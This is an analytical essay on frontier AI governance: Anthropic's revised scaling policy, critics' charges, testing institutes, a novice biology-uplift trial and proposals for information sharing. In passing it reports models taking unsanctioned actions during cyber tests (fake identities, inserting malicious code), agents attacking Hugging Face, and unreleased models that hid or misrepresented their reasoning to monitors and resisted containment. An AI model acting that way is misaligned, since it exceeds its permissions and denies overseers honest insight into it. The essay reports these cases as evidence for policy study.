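- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
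- A single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards. The research organisation RAND had described its top level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

All three rest on an argument about collective action, a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. If one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Sofi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy lets the company respond flexibly instead of binding it in advance, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

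The argument depends on how a pause would affect everyone else. Suppose three companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 3 percent. If one pauses, the total falls to 2 percent, unless its absence makes the others more dangerous. The risk from each of the other two would have to rise above 1.5 percent before the pause did more harm than good. That could happen if the company that paused had been the main source of safety methods or of pressure for regulation. But Anthropic admits in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

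Anthropic argues that giving way to competition makes the world safer, but a company that simply wanted to keep selling would make the same argument. Commercial pressure is largely the collective-action problem described as a motive rather than a reason. Anthropic itself says that competition influenced the decision, so evidence of that influence doesn't settle the important question, which is whether giving way makes the world safer or mainly makes the company richer.

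The timing of version 3.0 looks bad. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that this ability was becoming hard to rule out. A model that crossed this threshold would have obliged the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic could instead have looked for a sharper test at the same level.

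Version 3.0 dropped the cyber category at an equally awkward moment. The previous version had warned that models able to automate destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but had left the threshold undecided, and Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 did not settle it. The new version took effect on February 24, the same day Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview, the best hacking model it had built.

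However, Anthropic withheld the model from general release six weeks later over this same danger, so if it had been clearing the way for a quick sale, it did not take the opportunity. Perhaps it mainly wanted the freedom to decide each case for itself, which is commercially valuable even to a company that sometimes chooses caution.

### A mixed verdict from the Centre for the Governance of AI

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund write that they started out "rather negative" about the change and ended up more positive. They found that the old promise had been weaker than it looked. Even the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival bringing on a global catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version widened that exception to cover any rival about to pass one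 of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not correct the many readers who thought the promise was binding.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to understate danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing this penalty should make Anthropic franker about its models, but it also means that a frank report has fewer consequences. Williams and Freund doubt that a report in which Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk but defended a release would cause the same alarm as a pause.

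They think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not honour. But they note that Anthropic did not explain in version 3.0 why it removed the cyber, nuclear and radiological risks. They also argue that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if collective action is the real problem. In their view, it could also have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

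Others were harsher. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new text requires nothing before a release. Heidy Khlaaf saw the change as Anthropic dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised an open letter called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories conclude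 that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cited the February rewrite as evidence. They also accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

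The word "quietly" fits the 2024 footnote better than it fits version 3.0, which Anthropic announced in a long public explanation. Some critics also have interests of their own. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Anthropic's rival xAI, and one of xAI's founders signed. These ties do not make the charges false, and most of the well-known mathematicians and lawyers who signed have no obvious stake in a competitor.

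Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly, but twelve days later its chief executive defended the company's strategy at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that Anthropic can move the industry towards safer habits by setting an example, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to do so. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field, and that the company has made many mistakes.

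### Do companies exaggerate the threats?

Companies might also exaggerate dangers, because a model that could bring down a power grid sounds like a powerful product, and because frightened politicians may ask the companies to help write the rules.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article by Garance Burke, examined this charge in September. Both companies' chief executives had recently warned that their best models were dangerous and needed independent testing. Experts and former government evaluators told Burke that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. The warnings came shortly before the midterm elections and while both companies were looking ahead to selling shares.

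Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that talk of existential risk distracts from harms that are already happening, such as the use of AI in weapons that kill people. Her complaint is about categories, and it doesn't depend on companies being dishonest, since a company could sincerely believe in a distant catastrophe and still find it more comfortable to discuss than its military contracts.

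Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, since well before its share sale. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. The pause lasted two weeks and came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reposted Fortune newsletter.

A company's motives and timing cannot show that its warning is exaggerated, because a company reporting a real danger might have the same motives. It is better to check the warnings themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute independently confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step up in hacking ability. The model overrated some software flaws it found, but human reviewers confirmed that most of the flaws were serious, so the danger was not invented. Nobody can check warnings about superintelligent systems in the same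 way.

Lost sales are also evidence against the idea that companies exaggerate AI risks to make money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. By August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in yearly revenue. At that rate, losing 5 percent of revenue for four months by withholding a model would cost about $1.1 billion. The real figure could be much higher or lower, and the publicity surely won some customers. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon also makes it seem less likely that the company raises alarms to win government contracts.

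The frameworks themselves are weak evidence that companies exaggerate the danger. Anthropic removed several categories and repeatedly ruled that its newest model had fallen just short of a threshold, whereas a company that wanted to advertise danger would add categories and announce that its models had crossed the thresholds. The incentives may differ with the setting. A general warning in an essay is easy to make and may impress investors, while a formal finding about a particular model can bring costs and delay. A company could therefore overstate the danger of AI in general while understating the danger of the model it is about to sell.

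### Rules that suit the company

The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have let the government block a model only in narrow circumstances, and would have overridden state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. The bill doesn't fit well with an attempt to keep out competitors. An established company with that aim would normally ask for burdensome rules, since it can afford more lawyers than a start-up. If the bill was self-serving, Anthropic would have benefited from lighter regulation.

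Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft bill put months-old ideas into legal language because officials had asked to see them, and that it left out newer proposals. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it.

Amodei's November proposals were much stricter. He wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The shorter delay is consistent with the collective-action argument, since a company can accept a longer one if its rivals have to wait too. A delay that applies to everyone also suits the leading company by preserving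 its advantage.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, a gain of about $105 billion at the valuation from the share sale. That is far more than six weeks of revenue.

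Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. But the episode shows that caution does not have to hurt a company commercially. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Commercial pressure can therefore make a framework stricter as well as looser, if investors, staff or customers notice the difference.

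### Records that would separate the explanations

Dated internal records would be the most helpful evidence of whether Anthropic changed its policy because it had learned something or because of commercial pressure. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so drafts and minutes should exist. If safety staff had proposed the 2025 exemption for insiders months before Opus 4 had a launch date, that would suggest learning. Commercial pressure would be more plausible if the idea first came up when the security work was running late. An outside reviewer could read the minutes in confidence and publish only the dates and the reasons. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

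Requiring advance notice would make it harder for companies to loosen a safety rule just before a launch. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its safety policy by the day it takes effect, and California gives companies up to 30 days after a change to explain it. Under a 60-day notice rule, Anthropic would have had to publish version 2.2 by March 15, 2025, or launch Opus 4 under the stricter security standard. Changes that only make a rule stricter could take effect immediately.

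Companies could also judge each new model under both the old and new text for a year after a revision. Anthropic could say, for example, whether Mythos Preview would have crossed the entry-level researcher threshold that version 3.0 abolished. Readers could then see which safeguards or other duties, if any, the company had avoided because of the change, and decide whether they were worth keeping. OpenAI would have to resume testing for persuasion before it could make the same comparison.

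To test the charge of exaggeration, a reviewer would need the sales forecasts that executives saw before they withheld a model. The reviewer could also compare a company's public warnings with what it tells investors, because shareholders can sue over false statements in a share offering. If Anthropic called the same danger a threat to humanity in its essays and a minor business risk in its prospectus, it would have misled one of the two audiences.

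## Who has the knowledge to judge?

Meeting minutes and sales forecasts could show why a company changed a threshold, but not whether the new threshold is set at the right level. To judge that, someone has to understand the model, the people who might misuse it and the relevant weapons science. No organisation has all of this knowledge. Taking the decision away from companies would improve it only if the new decision-maker knew enough or could find out.

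Rebecca Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), she and Cassidy Nelson argue that companies and governments each lack knowledge that the other has. The table also covers public testing institutes and outside scientists.

| | What they know | What they lack |
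|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Unreleased models, full test results, what users ask | Classified intelligence on who is seeking weapons, and how |
| Intelligence and defence agencies | Which states and groups want weapons, and what has held them back | Data on suspicious users, early access to models |
| Public testing institutes | How models from several companies compare on the same tests | In Britain and the United States, a legal right to see a model |
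| Outside scientists | How laboratory work goes in practice, with no model to sell | Access to unreleased models, user data and secret intelligence |

The missing intelligence affects which threats companies test for. Hersman and Nelson think companies focus too much on a lone attacker with a virus, and too little on states, organised groups, chemical weapons and improvised explosives. Making sarin takes different steps from making a virus, so a company can learn little about chemical risk from a virology test. They also suspect that companies have retreated from some safety commitments partly because they lack the classified data to carry them out. Hersman and Nelson give no direct evidence for this, but it would help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic no longer set thresholds for nuclear weapons, where much of the useful knowledge is secret.

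Intelligence agencies may understand a threat but lack access to the AI model that could worsen it. For example, an analyst may know that a foreign weapons programme is stuck on one step of production, but she can't find out whether a new model would help with that step until she can use the model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Companies also know less about their own models than the test scores suggest. By 2025 the best models outscored experts on written tests of virology and laboratory methods. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

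Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked by themselves, four hours a day, on tasks that together resemble making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructions or guidance on which materials to choose. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

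The main result depended on three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be luck. The AI group did better on several secondary measures:

- In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the others. The gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80 percent against 63 percent).
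- The AI group finished that task about six days sooner.
- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and a beginner may not notice these mistakes. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

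A company that sets a threshold for novices from written tests may therefore overestimate how much its model helps them. Five weeks before the trial began, Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, one of the models the participants could use. Anthropic may have been more cautious than it needed to be, but the trial can't establish that. Because so few people in either group finished the core tasks, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 percent. With a rate near 7 percent in the internet group, they would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

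The trial does not contradict Anthropic's results either. Both the uplift that Anthropic measured for Opus 4 and the company's warning level fall inside the trial's interval, although the two studies measured different things.

The Frontier Model Forum paid for part of the trial, along with Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the Packard Foundation. The Forum's members sell AI models, so a finding of little uplift suits them. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board that approved publication, and staff from several AI companies helped with the study. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering the main outcome in advance and writing their analysis code before they knew who was in which group. They lowered one pass mark after the trial, but still before they knew the groups.

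The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some tasks, so the trial covers only part of the work needed to make a weapon. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes.

The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. When Claude Mythos 5.2 launched in November, the data were more than 14 months old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because specialised biology models already make fewer errors with DNA sequences and people are getting better at using AI. A laboratory could shorten the delay by running the same trial continuously, with new participants and current models. The results would still be months behind the newest release, but readers could see whether the uplift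 was growing.

### Testing institutes in Britain, the United States and Germany

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. It has also documented behaviour that reflects badly on the developers. During its cyber tests, Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

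However, the institute cannot legally require companies to provide their models. Its access depends on their goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this access has been under threat. Like METR, the institute therefore has a reason to avoid offending the companies.

In October the British government set aside £165 million for AI biosecurity (EconoTimes, *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory (EconoTimes, *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026). The laboratory could repeat the novice trial with newer models, but it would depend heavily on two companies whose products it might test.

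The American centre has much less money than the British one. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a government loan that brought the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million, which makes the British budget almost six times as large. The think tank IFP estimated that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year.

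The centre has also lost two leaders. In April the White House removed a new director after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent director in November. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. More recently, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House will tone down findings the industry dislikes.

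Transformer describes the American centre's technical staff as some of the best in Washington. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that the American centre found. The centre may have reported problems privately, but outsiders cannot tell.

Some of the centre's tasks could conflict. NIST, its parent agency, says the centre should develop tests with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If the centre found an American model dangerous, it would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict the model.

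The centre relies partly on contractors for its tests. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks made with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test could help fill the gap in chemical testing that worries Hersman and Nelson. But Scale sells its services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. The government may have little choice but to use contractors. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing covered by FedScoop that the experts it needs can earn far more in the private sector.

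Germany decided on June 8, 2026, to found its own institute, two months after its cybersecurity agency had been unable to test Claude Mythos Preview. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institute began as a "virtual" body drawing on that agency and the Federal Network Agency, and was formally announced by the government on August 31. The founding decision seems to be mainly about cyber risks, though the government plans to widen the scope. Some proposals would add CBRN weapons and loss of control. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of making the institute a state-owned company, which could give it more freedom to set pay.

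The German institute will not regulate anyone. Interest groups argued that AI developers would cooperate more readily with a body clearly separate from the regulators. They are probably right, but the institute would then have no power to act on its knowledge, which the EU's AI Office needs in order to use its own powers. The AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, and the Commission could choose people from the institute. Developers might then start to treat the institute as a regulator.

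### The June dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The best-known public clash between a government and a company over a model's safety came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), Anthropic disputed the decision, saying that a narrow, non-universal jailbreak had triggered it. Anthropic restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government.

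A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, while a narrow one works only for some. The two sides may therefore have agreed that the jailbreak worked but disagreed about how much it mattered. If so, the dispute was mainly about how much risk to accept, and better testing might not have settled it.

The American centre seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown. Transformer reports that the centre's results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. The administration barred the centre from publishing assessments the same month, so outsiders can't tell whether its results differed from Anthropic's. A government can therefore employ good testers and still make a badly informed decision if nobody is required to consider their findings.

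### Models that stay inside the company

Public institutes mostly test models that a company is about to release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Anthropic's staff used it heavily alongside Mythos 5 for coding, agentic work and generating data, but had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

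Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. The account is based on more than two dozen sources, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

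The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people may not be typical of two companies with thousands of employees. But the companies' published replies did not dispute the main claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

One of Anthropic's unreleased models produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model, but they would need access to check whether the model is under control.

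Some employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. This weakens the argument that companies should decide because they know the most, since the people who know the models best may not make the decisions.

Keeping a model inside the company greatly reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse it, which is why Anterola and colleagues estimated that models available only to company staff would add almost no cybercrime. But their estimate covers only human criminals. It leaves out models that act on their own, such as the unreleased ones that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

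Some existing rules apply only when a company releases a model. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's 30-day review comes before a developer gives a model to trusted partners, so the government may never review a model that stays inside the company. California's confidential summaries cover internal use, but they normally arrive only every three months, so a company's staff could be using a stronger model before officials have read about the previous one.

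Anyone can test an open model without a company's permission, so outsiders can learn something about closed models by waiting for open ones to match them. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A tester who relied on open models would therefore be at least four months behind, plus however long the closed model's developer had used it before release.

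### Joint teams and a fusion centre

Hersman and Nelson want joint teams of government and company staff, cleared to see both classified intelligence and company data. In July 2026 Hersman, now at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a permanent body for this work, called an AI Threat Fusion Center. Its staff would combine intelligence with what companies see, run classified tests of new models and pass on warnings in a crisis. She would start with biological threats.

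Suppose an AI company notices many questions about getting round export controls on one type of laboratory equipment. Its staff might think these customers only have paperwork problems. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign weapons programme wants that equipment, but not that the programme's buyers are using a chatbot. Together, the company and the agency could write a realistic threat model and test for it.

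The companies' knowledge is easier to share than the government's. A law could require a developer to let inspectors test a model in a secure room, but a government can't safely give every AI company its intelligence on weapons buyers. This is a good reason to bring the evidence together inside government, provided it employs people who can understand the models.

Hersman expects the number of cleared company staff to stay small, because clearance is slow and limited to US citizens. Most staff would have to work from less secret versions of the intelligence. Companies also risk breaking export law if they pass on a finding that could help someone build a weapon. She therefore wants legal protection for companies that share information in good faith.

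She also wants a governing structure that includes the companies, and firewalls to stop officials from using shared information for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". Few companies would volunteer damaging information without such promises. But if the centre learned that a model's safeguards had failed, officials might not be able to use the evidence to take the model off the market, depending on whether a forced withdrawal counted as punishment. The company would also have a say in running the body that had tested its model.

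Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. If the centre wrongly assumed that only a specialist could complete a certain production step, the error might persist in every later assessment, because most outside scientists could not see it. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) describes a similar problem with private battlefield software, which can give commanders a clearer picture but make it harder for outsiders to learn how the software produced it. In a fusion centre, officials would depend on companies to choose which user behaviour to report, and outsiders could not ask what the companies had left out.

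Much of this information could be public. The centre would have to protect its intelligence sources and the technical details of weapons, but it could publish its test methods and the kind of attacker it assumed for each model. Congress could also appoint a few scientists with security clearances and no ties to the companies or agencies, and let them see everything. They would need the right to say publicly that they disagreed with a verdict, even if they could not reveal their reasons.
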